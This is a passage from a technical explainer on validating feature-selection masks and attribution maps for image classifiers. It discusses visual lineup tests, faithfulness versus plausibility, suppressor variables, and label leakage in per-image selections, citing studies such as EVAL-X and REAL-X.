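Viewers who see the same lineup are not fully independent, however, even if they never talk to each other. One null mask may have a conspicuous clump that draws everyone's attention. In the extreme case, all five viewers always pick the same picture. That picture is the real mask with probability 0.05, so five successes out of five would be no more surprising than a single viewer's success. VanderPlas, Röttger and colleagues, in *Statistical significance calculations for scenarios in visual inference*, account for this with a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how the viewers' attention might divide among the panels. If every possible division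 is equally likely, the chance of at least two successes in five rises from 0.023 to 0.036.

The documentation of *vinference*, a software package for these experiments, describes three designs: all viewers see the same lineup, each viewer sees different nulls, or each viewer sees different data and nulls. New nulls alone would not remove the dependence between viewers' choices, because everyone would still see the same real mask, and it might be the one with the conspicuous clump. The cleanest design would give each of the five viewers a real-label mask from a new seed and 19 new nulls. This requires 100 training runs, which is practical for a small MNIST network.

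### What success and failure mean

*Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) explains that if viewers reliably find the real plot, the data behind it differ from the data behind the others. For a mask, this means that the real labels visibly changed the ranking, but not that the ranking is good. If the plotting code kept the 50 lowest-scoring pixels in all 20 masks instead of the 50 highest, viewers might still find the real one. They might also find it because the labels led the network to a flaw in the data.

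A Type III error is rejecting a null hypothesis for the wrong reason. Li, Cook and colleagues (2023) discuss it in *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests*, a study of plots used to check regression models. In that study, a test for unequal variance also rejected its null hypothesis when the real problem was a curve that the model had missed. To reduce this risk with masks, viewers can say what made their choice stand out, and the researcher can check whether that feature is the one the paper claims. An answer such as "This one has fewer pixels along the bottom" would be poor support for a claim about strokes that separate 3s from 8s.

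Failure is also ambiguous, partly because a small panel can miss a real difference. If each viewer independently has a 40% chance of finding the real mask, at least two of five will find it only 66% of the time. With ten viewers and a threshold of three, the success rate rises to 83% and the chance of a false discovery falls to about 0.012. A good mask may also resemble its null maps, because the informative pixels and the variable pixels on MNIST are in much the same places.

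A lineup is unnecessary if the predicted difference is easy to measure. Li and colleagues advise against using one where an adequate conventional test exists, since recruiting viewers takes more work. For the image pairs described earlier, in which the label names the left digit, one could count the top-50 pixels in the left half. If the count is higher for the real mask than for all of 99 permuted-label masks, the p-value is 0.01. A lineup is useful when nobody can say in advance what the difference will look like. It is also less likely to flag trivial differences. Li and colleagues found that conventional tests for regression often flagged defects too small to matter. Similarly, with enough training runs, a numerical test could detect that the real labels move two or three pixels, which a viewer would rarely notice.

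### How well people judge maps

People differ both in how well they see differences and in how readily they report them. Long and Kay (2024) separated the two in *Old Wine in a New Bottle?*, using data from an earlier experiment by Reda and Szafir. Fifty-nine people each judged 96 lineups of four colour-coded plots. In half of the lineups, one plot came from a different distribution than the other three, and in the other half all four came from the same one. Participants could pick a plot or answer that they saw no difference.

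One participant picked a plot in 36 of the 48 trials with a real difference, but also in 15 of the 48 without one. The hit rate was therefore 75% and the false-alarm rate 31%. Long and Kay measured sensitivity as

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on a standard normal curve. This gave 1.16, where zero would mean that the participant could not tell the two kinds of trial apart. Two other participants had similar sensitivity for most colour maps, but one was much readier to report a difference, even though the instructions had told both that half the trials contained none. An author who looks at a single mask and calls it meaningful is in the same position as a participant with an unknown false-alarm rate.

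The average participant was most sensitive with a rainbow colour map and least sensitive with shades of blue. This doesn't show that rainbow colours are safe for masks, because participants had to spot the one plot in four that differed, and false edges that appear in all four do little harm in that task.

Studies of attribution maps often measure whether people find a map convincing, not whether they can recognise a correct one. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, trained networks to resist small malicious changes to images and smoothed their internal signals. The 65 participants in their study judged the maps from these smoothed networks to be more sufficient and trustworthy. On ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes, the smoothed network classified 66.6% of the images correctly, compared with 96.3% for an ordinary one. High ratings for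 a map therefore do not show that the network is good, since a map can faithfully explain a poor network. In the colour-map study by Labarta and colleagues, people did little better than guessing on tasks that had right and wrong answers.

Attribution maps that all highlight a sensible location can still differ in how well they identify what a classifier depends on. In September 2026, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen published *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, which compares attribution maps for a classifier of breast MRI scans. In the malignant case they display, every method designed to explain a particular diagnosis highlighted the lesion, so a reader would have had little reason to reject any of them. They removed parts of the scans from the classifier's calculations, starting with the parts each map scored highest, and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's confidence.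 A lower area means the map better identified the parts the classifier depended on. Over 116 test scans, GradCAM scored 0.336, HiResCAM 0.417 and a random order 0.512. In the displayed case, GradCAM's map was the most diffuse, so a reader who preferred tidy maps might have ranked it last.

None of these studies used global masks, so they don't show how often people accept poor MNIST masks as sensible. Buja and colleagues describe a second procedure that could, called the Rorschach, which measures how often people find structure in plots that have none. A researcher would show viewers permuted-label masks one at a time and ask whether each looks sensible. Viewers should believe that a real mask may be among them, or they might stop looking carefully, so a program can insert one with a known probability. If a viewer called 16 of 20 permuted-label masks sensible, the estimated acceptance rate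 would be 80%, with a 95% interval from about 56% to 94%.

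## From selected pixels to a model's reasoning

A successful lineup shows that the labels shaped the ranking, but readers usually want to conclude more than this. When the selected pixels lie along the loops of an 8, it is tempting to think that the network recognises an 8 by its loops. The argument has three steps:

1. These pixels have the highest scores.
2. Therefore, they matter to the model.
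3. Therefore, the model uses what a person sees there.

Anyone can check the first statement against the list of scores, but the other two don't follow from it. A pixel can score highly without mattering to the model, and it can matter for reasons unrelated to the stroke a person sees.

### Which model the pixels matter to

A mask describes, at most, the network that learned it. Liao and colleagues used a small fully connected network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. The softmax gives every pixel a positive score, so this network always received all 784 pixels, some fainter than others, and never a selection of 50. The user selects the top 50 from the ranking afterwards and passes them to random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which were not used to choose them.

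Even for the network that learned the mask, a high score doesn't guarantee a large effect, because a large weight can make up for a low score. A penalty on large weights would make such cases rarer.

Networks trained on the same images can also depend on very different pixels. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, using CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes. They hid the pixels of each photograph one at a time, always choosing the pixel whose removal least reduced a trained convolutional network's confidence in its prediction. They kept the last 5% of pixels, about 51 of 1,024, and gave these reduced images to other networks. The table shows the results for pixels selected using one network with the ResNet18 design.

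| Network classifying the reduced images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The ResNet18 that selected the pixels | 94.8% |
| Another ResNet18, trained on full images | 25.8% |
| A ResNet20, trained on full images | 29.2% |
| A VGG16, trained on full images | 27.5% |
| New ResNet18s, trained on the reduced images | 95.0% |
| New ResNet20s, trained on the reduced images | 94.9% |
| New VGG16s, trained on the reduced images | 94.9% |

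The second ResNet18 differed from the first only in its random initialization, yet it misclassified about three-quarters of the reduced images. Part of the reason may be that images with 95% of their pixels blanked out are unlike its training data. The network used to select the pixels hadn't been trained on such images either, but the pixels were chosen to suit it.

The last three rows correspond to downstream accuracy, the usual way to judge a selection. They show that new networks can learn to classify the reduced images, but not how poorly existing networks classified them. They may also overstate how much information the pixels themselves contain. The new ResNet20s were more accurate on these reduced images than ResNet20s were on full ones (92.5%), which suggests that the choice of pixels partly revealed the first network's prediction. This is a risk with per-image masks but not with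 a global one.

A network trained on selected pixels also shows little about one trained on full images. New ResNet18s trained on the reduced images scored 95.0% on those images but averaged only 20.9% on full ones. Carter and colleagues warn that such a network may not rely on the same features as one trained on full images. Similarly, a random forest's accuracy with 50 MNIST pixels doesn't show which pixels influence a network that receives all 784.

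### The same pixels can support different rules

We can know that a network depends on 50 particular pixels without knowing how it uses them. If each pixel is either black or white, the pixels can form 2⁵⁰ patterns, and the mask is compatible with many ways of sorting those patterns into classes.

Two networks could separate 0s from 1s using the same 50 pixels, a few in the centre of the frame and many in a ring around it. One network checks whether the centre is empty. The other adds up the brightness of all 50 pixels, which works because a 0 usually has more ink on the ring than a 1 has in the centre. The masks could be identical, and a reader would probably say that both networks detect the hole in the 0, though only the first does. Shuffling the brightness values among the 50 pixels of each image would distinguish the networks, since it leaves the total unchanged but can put ink in the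 hole.

A global score also has no sign and isn't specific to any class. A pixel may score high because ink there supports an 8, because ink there counts against an 8, or because the pixel helps distinguish between two other digits.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility is how sensible a map looks to a person, and faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model's output depends on. Neither guarantees the other. Poolpol and colleagues point out that a map may highlight a lesion even though changing that region hardly affects the prediction. A map may also faithfully highlight something of no medical interest. In their breast MRI study, GradCAM and Gradient Attention Rollout produced noticeably different maps for scans without lesions, yet both averaged 0.336 on the deletion test. Preferring one map by eye would therefore have meant responding to something the test did not measure.

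An attribution map might highlight a bright logo whatever the network has learned, so the highlighting alone doesn't show that the network relies on the logo. In a well-known case from 2019, the maps for a classifier of horses and cars highlighted a photographer's watermark, which was more common in one class than the other. Many people concluded that the maps had revealed the network's reliance on the watermark.

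In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this with 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs. They made three versions of the dataset. In the informative version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the uninformative version, it appeared on half of each. The third version had no watermarks. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starts per split.

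The networks trained on the informative version used the watermark. Clark and colleagues measured performance by the AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen dog as more dog-like than a randomly chosen cat. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Watermark in training | Test: informative | Test: uninformative | Test: no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
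| Uninformative | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| Absent | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The values in the first row fall sharply when the watermark stops predicting the class, while those in the second hardly change. A method that reveals what a network has learned should therefore give clearly different maps for the two kinds of network.

Clark and colleagues made maps for every test photograph, once with the watermark and once without. They used Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), all of which trace the output back to the pixels. For each map, they divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average importance of all pixels, so a ratio of 1 means that the watermark received no special attention. On photographs without a watermark, the ratios for the same pixels were close to 1. These are the averages for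 photographs with one:

| Method | Informative in training | Uninformative in training | Absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

An edge filter, which uses no network, gave 1.7. Every method gave the watermark the most importance in networks trained without watermarked images.

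Across all three kinds of network, the presence of a watermark in the test photograph explained 45% to 67% of the variance in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained at most 3%. Someone who saw a highlighted watermark could therefore infer almost nothing about whether the network used it to tell dogs from cats.

Comparing these percentages is a little unfair to the methods. Each calculation included photographs with and without a watermark, so the large effect of the watermark's presence left less variance for training to explain. But in the comparison of informative with uninformative training, the watermark's presence left 30% to 39% of the variance unexplained, and training accounted for at most about a tenth of that. Training might have had a larger effect if the watermark had predicted the class perfectly instead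 of having an 80/20 split.

Some of the highlighting may also be faithful. Networks trained without watermarks performed worse when half the test photographs had one (0.871 against 0.898), so the watermark did affect their outputs. A map that highlights the watermark may correctly show this disturbance, but it isn't evidence of something the network had learned about dogs.

### Why brightness affects the maps

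Clark and colleagues found stronger evidence against the maps by reversing the colour encoding, so that 0 meant bright and 1 meant dark, and retraining the networks. The photographs contained the same information, and the networks performed about as well as before. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark's pixels less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated Gradients changed in the same way for networks that had seen watermarks in training. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark.

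For example, suppose a model takes one pixel with brightness x and outputs 2x. If x = 0.9, multiplying the gradient by the input gives the pixel an importance of 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. With the reversed encoding, the input is z = 1 − x = 0.1, and the same output is 2 − 2z. The importance is now −2 × 0.1 = −0.2, which is one-ninth the size, although the picture and the output have not changed.

Many methods behave in roughly this way. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, studied methods that satisfy three common requirements. The importances must add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the image and for a reference image. A feature that never affects the output must get zero. The map for a sum of two models must be the sum of their maps. For a linear model, any such method must return the gradient multiplied by the difference between the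 image and the reference. A smooth nonlinear model adds a remainder, whose possible size grows with the model's curvature under a further continuity condition. An all-zero reference image favors pixels with large values.

A second experiment changed the lighting of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. Networks trained on data in which animals tended to appear in dark photographs and vehicles in bright ones learned this shortcut, and their AUROC fell from 0.968 to 0.643 when lighting no longer predicted the class. But four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brightened photographs and less in darkened ones, whether or not the networks had learned the shortcut. The fifth, deconvolution, did better, giving lightness extra importance in both brightened and darkened photographs, and only for networks trained with the shortcut.

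Clark and colleagues used one basic network design and default settings for the methods. They also did not control the information in the animals, which the methods may have rated as more important than the watermark in some photographs. They do not rule out that learning has some influence on the maps.

### How far this applies to learned masks

The 3% figure does not apply to a global mask. Training fixes the mask before testing, so it cannot be adjusted for a logo in one photograph. Training also adjusts the mask's scores to reduce the loss, so the labels influence them directly, which is not true of a map computed after training.

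The advantage of bright pixels may carry over, however. If uᵢ = xᵢmᵢ is the masked value of pixel i, the loss changes with the score according to

∂L/∂mᵢ = xᵢ · ∂L/∂uᵢ.

This is again a gradient multiplied by an input. An image where the pixel is zero gives no direct signal for changing that pixel's score, even if the absence of ink identifies the digit. Over a training set, pixels that are often bright receive more of this signal than pixels that are usually dark.

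To test whether this affects a mask, a researcher could reverse the encoding of MNIST, so that ink is 0 and background is 1, and train again with several seeds. If the new top 50 pixels differ from the old ones by more than the top 50 varies between seeds, the encoding has influenced the selection. However, border pixels would then always equal 1, and they might score highly because the network could use them as a constant offset, like the always-one feature in Kohavi and John's example.

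### Pixels that help by cancelling noise

A pixel that carries no information about the label by itself can still matter to a model, which can use it to suppress noise in another pixel. A feature used this way is called a suppressor variable. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains the idea with two measurements of brain activity, and the same arithmetic works for two pixels.

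Let the label s be 0 or 1, and let d be 1 in bright light and 0 in dim light. All four combinations of s and d are equally likely. Pixel A lies on the object and records s + d. Pixel B lies on the background and records only d.

| Label s | Light d | Pixel A | Pixel B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Pixel B alone is useless, since it is 0 and 1 equally often for each label. Pixel A alone allows 75% accuracy, because a value of 1 could come from either label. Subtracting B from A allows 100% accuracy. This gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of −1, which are equal in size.

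A suppressor can have the larger weight. If the light appears in B at a tenth of its strength in A, the model has to multiply B by −10 to cancel it. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* gives the general form of this model, with arbitrary strengths for the signal and the noise. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, two measurements have correlated noise, and only the first measurement differs between the classes. The best linear classifier gives the second measurement twice the weight of the first. The correlation with the label is 0.83 for the first measurement alone and 0.92 for the weighted sum.

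A mask that keeps A and B is the correct choice of two pixels. A reader who saw a highlighted background pixel might reject the mask or invent a reason why the background identifies the object. MNIST has no lighting, but a pixel that mainly indicates pen thickness could play a similar role. It could help the network distinguish whether ink at another position belongs to a stroke that identifies the digit or to the edge of a thick stroke.

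It isn't clear what it means for a model to "use" pixel B. If someone turns on a light, A and B both rise by 1 and the output stays the same. If someone edits B alone, the output changes. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that examples like this make "using a feature" ambiguous. They also note that a selection of only a few features can still include a suppressor.

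The same paper criticises faithfulness tests for giving high scores to maps that highlight suppressors. In the two-pixel example, setting B to zero lowers the accuracy from 100% to 75%, so the test counts B as important. This seems correct about the model, which does depend on B, but it would be a mistake to conclude that B contains information about the label. An engineer removing unnecessary inputs should keep B, while a scientist looking for where the classes differ should ignore it.

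For a linear model with one output, the 2013 paper separates the two roles by calculating the covariance between each feature and the model's output instead of reading the weights. Covariance measures how far the two rise and fall together. In the example, the output is s, so the covariance is 0.25 for A and zero for B. For a learned mask, a rough equivalent would be to report each selected pixel's association with the label beside its score. A high-scoring pixel with no such association may be a suppressor, or it may carry information that appears only in combination with other pixels. For example, if the label is true when exactly one of two independent pixels has ink, and each has ink half the time, neither pixel alone is associated with the label, but together they determine it.

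### Accurate predictions from pixels that look meaningless

A mask that makes no sense to a person may still be a good one. Carter and colleagues asked four people to classify 100 of the reduced CIFAR-10 images, all made from photographs that the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. With 5% of the pixels, people were right 19.2% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people who see the full photographs. The networks that had selected the pixels classified the reduced test images with 92.5% to 94.8% accuracy, and were slightly more confident on average than with the full images.

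Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a network confidently predicts a class from parts of an image that contain nothing a person would recognise as relevant. They also found it in ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. In a picture of a pizza, the pixels that sufficed for a confident prediction lay mostly on the plate's outline and the table, and in a picture of a traffic light they were in the sky. Networks retrained on 10% of each image's pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77% for the original network on full images.

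They conclude that a faithful method should return such nonsensical pixels if the network relies on them, and that a method designed to match human expectations could mislead its users. A reader judging by visual inspection would therefore reject the faithful map and accept the misleading one.

However, the experiments show only that these pixels are sufficient, not that the network depends on them when it is given the whole photograph. Suppose a network outputs "pizza" whenever it detects either a round plate or melted cheese. In a photograph with both, the plate alone is sufficient, but removing it doesn't change the output. The selection procedure also searches for pixels that keep one network's confidence high, so it may find combinations that exploit that network's peculiarities. The poor results of the second ResNet18 fit this explanation.

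The locations of the selected pixels also depended on the search procedure. For ResNet20, many of the selected CIFAR-10 pixels lay along the bottom edge, which Carter and colleagues traced to the way their procedure broke ties. A faster procedure, which uses gradients to hide pixels, selected many pixels near the edges. Both procedures found sets of pixels that were sufficient for confident predictions, so two maps of the selected pixels could look quite different for the same network and both be accurate.

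A strange-looking mask may also accurately reflect a network that works well on the benchmark but poorly elsewhere. At every confidence level tested, confident predictions required fewer pixels for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. Carter and colleagues then randomly removed 20% of the pixels during training and testing, which increased the number of pixels required for a confident prediction. For ResNet20, accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 92.5% to 91.0%, but accuracy on images with added noise, blur and similar damage rose from 69.4% to 75.5%.

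Anyone who sees an odd pattern in a global MNIST mask should check for constant pixels and indexing errors before rejecting the mask. If the selected pixels vary across images, the code is correct, and a new classifier does well with those pixels on test images, the mask's odd appearance is not a reason to call the selection bad.

### What people recognise in 50 pixels

Readers know what digits look like, so they can complete one from a few dots. A short row of bright pixels above a slanting line is enough to suggest a 7. This ability depends on seeing which pixels are next to each other, but the network used by Liao and colleagues has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbors.

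Suppose we shuffle the pixels of every image in the same way, as in the test described earlier, and reorder the network's weights to match. The network's outputs stay the same, but a person looking at the 50 selected pixels would see only scattered dots.

The classifiers that Liao and colleagues trained afterwards don't need the original layout either. A decision tree tests one pixel at a time, regardless of its position, and a nearest-neighbour classifier adds up differences over all the pixels in any order. Whether a person can recognise the digit therefore depends on a layout that these models don't need. Convolutional networks do process neighbouring pixels together, but a recognisable picture still wouldn't show that such a network had used the overall shape.

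A better test would show people the reduced digits without the originals and check whether they misread the same ones as the classifier. If people misread 10% of 10,000 digits and the classifier misread 6%, unrelated mistakes would overlap on about 60 digits. A much larger overlap would be consistent with people and the classifier using similar cues, but it would still be weak evidence. Some digits lose their distinguishing strokes when only 50 pixels remain, and those would be hard for any person or classifier to read, whatever cues they used.

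## Masks that differ from image to image

Per-image masks, unlike global masks, need to be checked for whether the positions of the revealed pixels give away the class. Many methods for making these masks train two networks together. A selector receives the whole image and chooses which pixels to reveal, and a predictor classifies the image from those pixels alone. The selector has enough information to classify the image itself, so it can encode the class in the positions it chooses. The predictor can then be very accurate even if the brightness of the revealed pixels is almost useless.

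### How positions can carry the answer

Suppose the selector may reveal one pixel of each MNIST image. It classifies the digit, then reveals a pixel in the top row: column 9 for a 0, column 10 for a 1, and so on up to column 18 for a 9. These pixels are black in almost every image. The predictor only has to learn which digit each column stands for, such as 3 for column 12. If the selector classifies 97% of the images correctly, so does the predictor.

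Liang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation*, called such codes combinatorial shortcuts. In their example, the selector hides the first half of the features for positive cases and the second half for negative ones.

Training usually minimises the predictor's loss plus λ times the number of revealed pixels, which can favour a code that signals the label through the choice of pixel. Revealing 50 pixels for what they show adds a penalty of 50λ, while a one-pixel code adds only λ. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that if the image determines the label and there are no more classes than pixels, the optimal solution reveals at most one pixel per image. Revealing one of 784 pixels, or none, gives 785 possible messages, more than enough for ten digits. Revealing up to two gives 307,721, enough to encode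 the selector's uncertainty too, such as 70% for a 4 and 30% for a 9.

A picture of the top-row code would show a single dot in the blank margin. One such picture looks odd, but a page of them sorted by class reveals the code, because the dot is in one place for every 3 and another for every 8.

Other codes are harder to see. If the method sets hidden pixels to zero, and black is also zero, the predictor gets the same input whether a black pixel is revealed or hidden, so the selector has to reveal lit pixels. It could divide the 784 pixels into ten interleaved groups, one per digit, and reveal any lit pixel from the group for the image's digit. *Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 19% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are lit, which is about 15 per group. The revealed pixel would then lie on a stroke, in a different place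 for different 3s.

With 50 pixels, a code for the digit's class can be practically invisible. The selector could spread the pixels sensibly over the digit and, at four places, choose between two neighbouring pixels. These choices give 16 combinations, enough to distinguish ten digits, and each pixel stays within one position of where a reader might expect it.

### Why a global mask cannot carry the code

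A global mask reveals the same positions in every image, so the positions cannot distinguish a 3 from an 8. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, make this precise. Let v be a set of pixels and a their values. A selection encodes the label if, for some selections that actually occur,

p(y | pixels v have values a, and the selector chose v) ≠ p(y | pixels v have values a).

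In the top-row code, the probability of a 3 is about 10% if we know only that the pixel in column 12 is black. It rises to about 97% if we also know that the selector chose that pixel. With a global mask, the selector always chooses the same v, so learning its choice doesn't change the probability.

The masks that Liao and colleagues averaged over a batch are an intermediate case. An average over many mixed digits carries little information about any one of them, but a batch of one image, or of only 3s, would bring the problem back. Liao and colleagues avoided it in their final evaluation by fixing the ranking before training the downstream classifiers.

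Averaging per-image masks into a global ranking removes the message but can leave a useless ranking. With the top-row code, the selector would choose each of the ten code pixels in about 10% of images and never choose any other pixel. The ten top-ranked pixels would be nearly constant across images, so a classifier trained on them would do little better than guessing. The accuracy of a selector and predictor trained together is therefore not evidence that averaging their masks gives a useful ranking.

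### An independent predictor

Jethani and colleagues found such codes in existing methods. They tested L2X, which reveals a fixed number of pixels, and INVASE, which penalises the number revealed. They also built BASE-X, a control that trains its two networks together. For each method, they used the setting that revealed the fewest pixels (one, for L2X) while keeping accuracy within 5% of that of a network given full images.

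Their test, EVAL-X, uses a separate predictor. During its training, each pixel is revealed or hidden by a coin flip, regardless of the image. The positions of the revealed pixels are then uninformative, so the predictor has to learn from their brightness. After training, it receives the pixels chosen by the selector under test.

Their own method, REAL-X, builds the same idea into training. Its predictor learns from random subsets, and its selector learns to choose pixels that help this predictor. The predictor never trains on the selector's choices, so it cannot learn a private code. These are the accuracies on 10,000 MNIST test images:

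| Method | Its own predictor | EVAL-X predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Full images | 97.8% | – |
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The 11.4% for L2X is what a classifier would get by always answering "1", since 1,135 of the test images are 1s.

Inspecting the pictures revealed less of the problem. BASE-X revealed few or no pixels for some 1s and 7s, which looks suspicious. INVASE revealed much the same pixels for every digit, as a global mask would, yet its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. Small differences between its masks may have encoded much of the information about the label. REAL-X revealed pixels along the digits or in places that help distinguish them.

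REAL-X also lost seven points, although its predictor had trained on random subsets too, probably because its selector had learned to exploit the errors of that particular predictor. The check should therefore use a new predictor, even for a method designed to prevent codes.

EVAL-X has a weakness when selections are small. In training, coin flips reveal 392 of the 784 pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 14, so the predictor never sees anything like a single pixel. This unfamiliar input could cause some of the fall in accuracy. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X on synthetic data with 11 features by training a separate model for each of the 2,048 subsets. EVAL-X gave slightly lower scores than these models, by at most 0.027 in AUROC, and changed the order of two methods on one of three datasets. This close agreement may not hold for 784 pixels, which have vastly more subsets.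 A simple precaution is to train the checking predictor on random subsets of the same size as the selections.

The same study used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. A network given full images reached 78.0% accuracy on 300 test images. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with EVAL-X, and BASE-X's fell from 74.3% to 51.7%. INVASE reached 52.3% with EVAL-X. With 300 test images, the standard error is about three points, so none of these three EVAL-X scores was clearly better than guessing, while REAL-X scored higher.

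Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 of the X-rays by whether the revealed regions were sufficient for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, BASE-X 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57. The radiologists could not have learned a code, so in this respect they resembled an independent predictor. But they only ranked the selections, so the study does not show how accurate their diagnoses from them would have been.

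### Selections that pass EVAL-X

A selector can also leave out the information that determined its choice. A doctor might use a blood test to decide whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray matters for a patient. If a selector uses the blood test in the same way but shows only the relevant scan, it leaves out a result that its choice depended on.

Puli and colleagues give an example with three coin flips, a, b and c. The label equals a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, in each case with probability 0.9. The selector reveals a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never reveals c.

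An EVAL-X predictor that receives only a should predict that the label equals a with 70% confidence, because it does not receive c. But this selector reveals a only when a is the relevant flip, so the prediction is right 90% of the time. A selector that always reveals a would score 70%. EVAL-X therefore gives a higher score to the selector whose choice depends on information it hides. If a predictor's confidence was accurate on random subsets, it is a warning sign when the predictor is right more often than its confidence implies on the selected ones.

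Puli and colleagues prove that a selection with the best possible EVAL-X score, measured by log-likelihood, never encodes. Here the best selection reveals c and the relevant flip, and scores −0.33, while the encoding selection scores −0.44. But a selector limited to one feature cannot reveal both. Puli and colleagues therefore propose STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty for any information about the label that the choice of features provides beyond the features' values.

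In the test images, the colour on the left determines which of two animal pictures on the right supplies the label. EVAL-X scored an encoding selector, which revealed only the relevant animal, at −0.41 and a selector that always revealed the lower animal at −0.61. STRIPE-X reversed the order, scoring them at −0.87 and −0.61. When limited to one patch per image, REAL-X made the same choice as the encoding selector on the whole dataset. (Ranganath was an author of both papers.) However, STRIPE-X depends on further trained models, and errors in those models could penalise a non-encoding selection.

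A selector can also classify an input first and then choose features that support that label. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes ten-token selections from film reviews, built using only a model's predicted labels and general associations between words and labels. These selections reached 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X and went undetected. On MNIST, the equivalent selector would classify an image as a 7 and then select the pixels that most suggest a 7 to the independent predictor. The selected pixels would look sensible but might not include the ones that led to the classification.

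### Preventing leaks

Liang and colleagues proposed training a second predictor on the hidden features and rewarding the selector when that predictor fails. This would discourage the top-row code, where the hidden pixels contain the whole digit, but not the code in the coin example, where the hidden features carry no information about the label.

A stricter approach limits what the selector can use. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, prove that a selector leaks nothing if and only if the probability of each selection depends solely on the values it reveals. Their smallest example has two independent yes-or-no features, and the label is their sum:

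| First feature | Second feature | What the selector reveals | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | First = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | Second = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Second = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

The selector never reveals more than one feature, but what it reveals is different for each row, so a predictor can always recover the label and both features.

To test whether real methods leak, Oosterhuis and colleagues built a problem with ten yes-or-no features and estimated the best accuracy possible without leakage for each number of revealed features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all exceeded it. TabNet predicted perfectly with two features, which is impossible from their values alone.

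Their own method, SUWR, starts with every feature hidden. It reveals one or more, uses their values to decide what to reveal next or whether to stop, and never hides a revealed feature again, so no decision can depend on a feature that stays hidden. Takahashi and colleagues' selector works similarly.

To avoid leakage, a selector must make its first choice independently of the image. If it may reveal only one feature, and every combination of feature values can occur, its choice cannot adapt to the image at all. On MNIST, SUWR had only a marginal advantage over the Concrete Autoencoder's global mask once both used more than 30 pixels. On Fashion-MNIST, where the methods chose 3×3 patches, SUWR did better with six patches than the Concrete Autoencoder did with ten. REAL-X was less accurate than both on both datasets, so leakage does not guarantee high test accuracy.

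Another approach makes hidden pixels hard to recognise. Senetaire and colleagues fill them with varied, plausible values instead of a constant. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, replace each pixel xᵢ with

zᵢ = mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)x̂ᵢ,

where x̂ᵢ is a random draw from the values that pixel i takes across the dataset. In synthetic tests, one feature determined which of the others mattered, so it was always important. INVASE selected it in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%, close to the 50% that their theory predicts for a leaking method. The median for both REAL-X and Hide&Seek was 100%. Hide&Seek took about five seconds to run, compared with 76 for REAL-X.

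It is less certain that this prevents leaks in images. The method draws each pixel separately, so the filling looks like speckle, while a revealed piece of a stroke is smooth. A predictor might learn to tell them apart. Ellinson and colleagues found no sign of leakage in synthetic data with correlations of up to 0.9, but their evidence on MNIST is visual. They trained on 3s and 8s, marked the four most important 3×3 patches in each image, and reported that only Hide&Seek and REAL-X consistently found the arcs on the left that distinguish the digits. All five methods they compared had at least 99.1% accuracy, so accuracy did not indicate which selections were better.

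### Checking a set of per-image masks

When masks differ from image to image, the positions of the selected pixels can encode the label. Training a new classifier on the masked images, a common way to evaluate a selection, does not detect this, because the new classifier can learn the code too. The first check should be to compare the accuracy of the method's own predictor with that of an independent predictor trained on random subsets of pixels. A large gap suggests that the positions encode part of the label.

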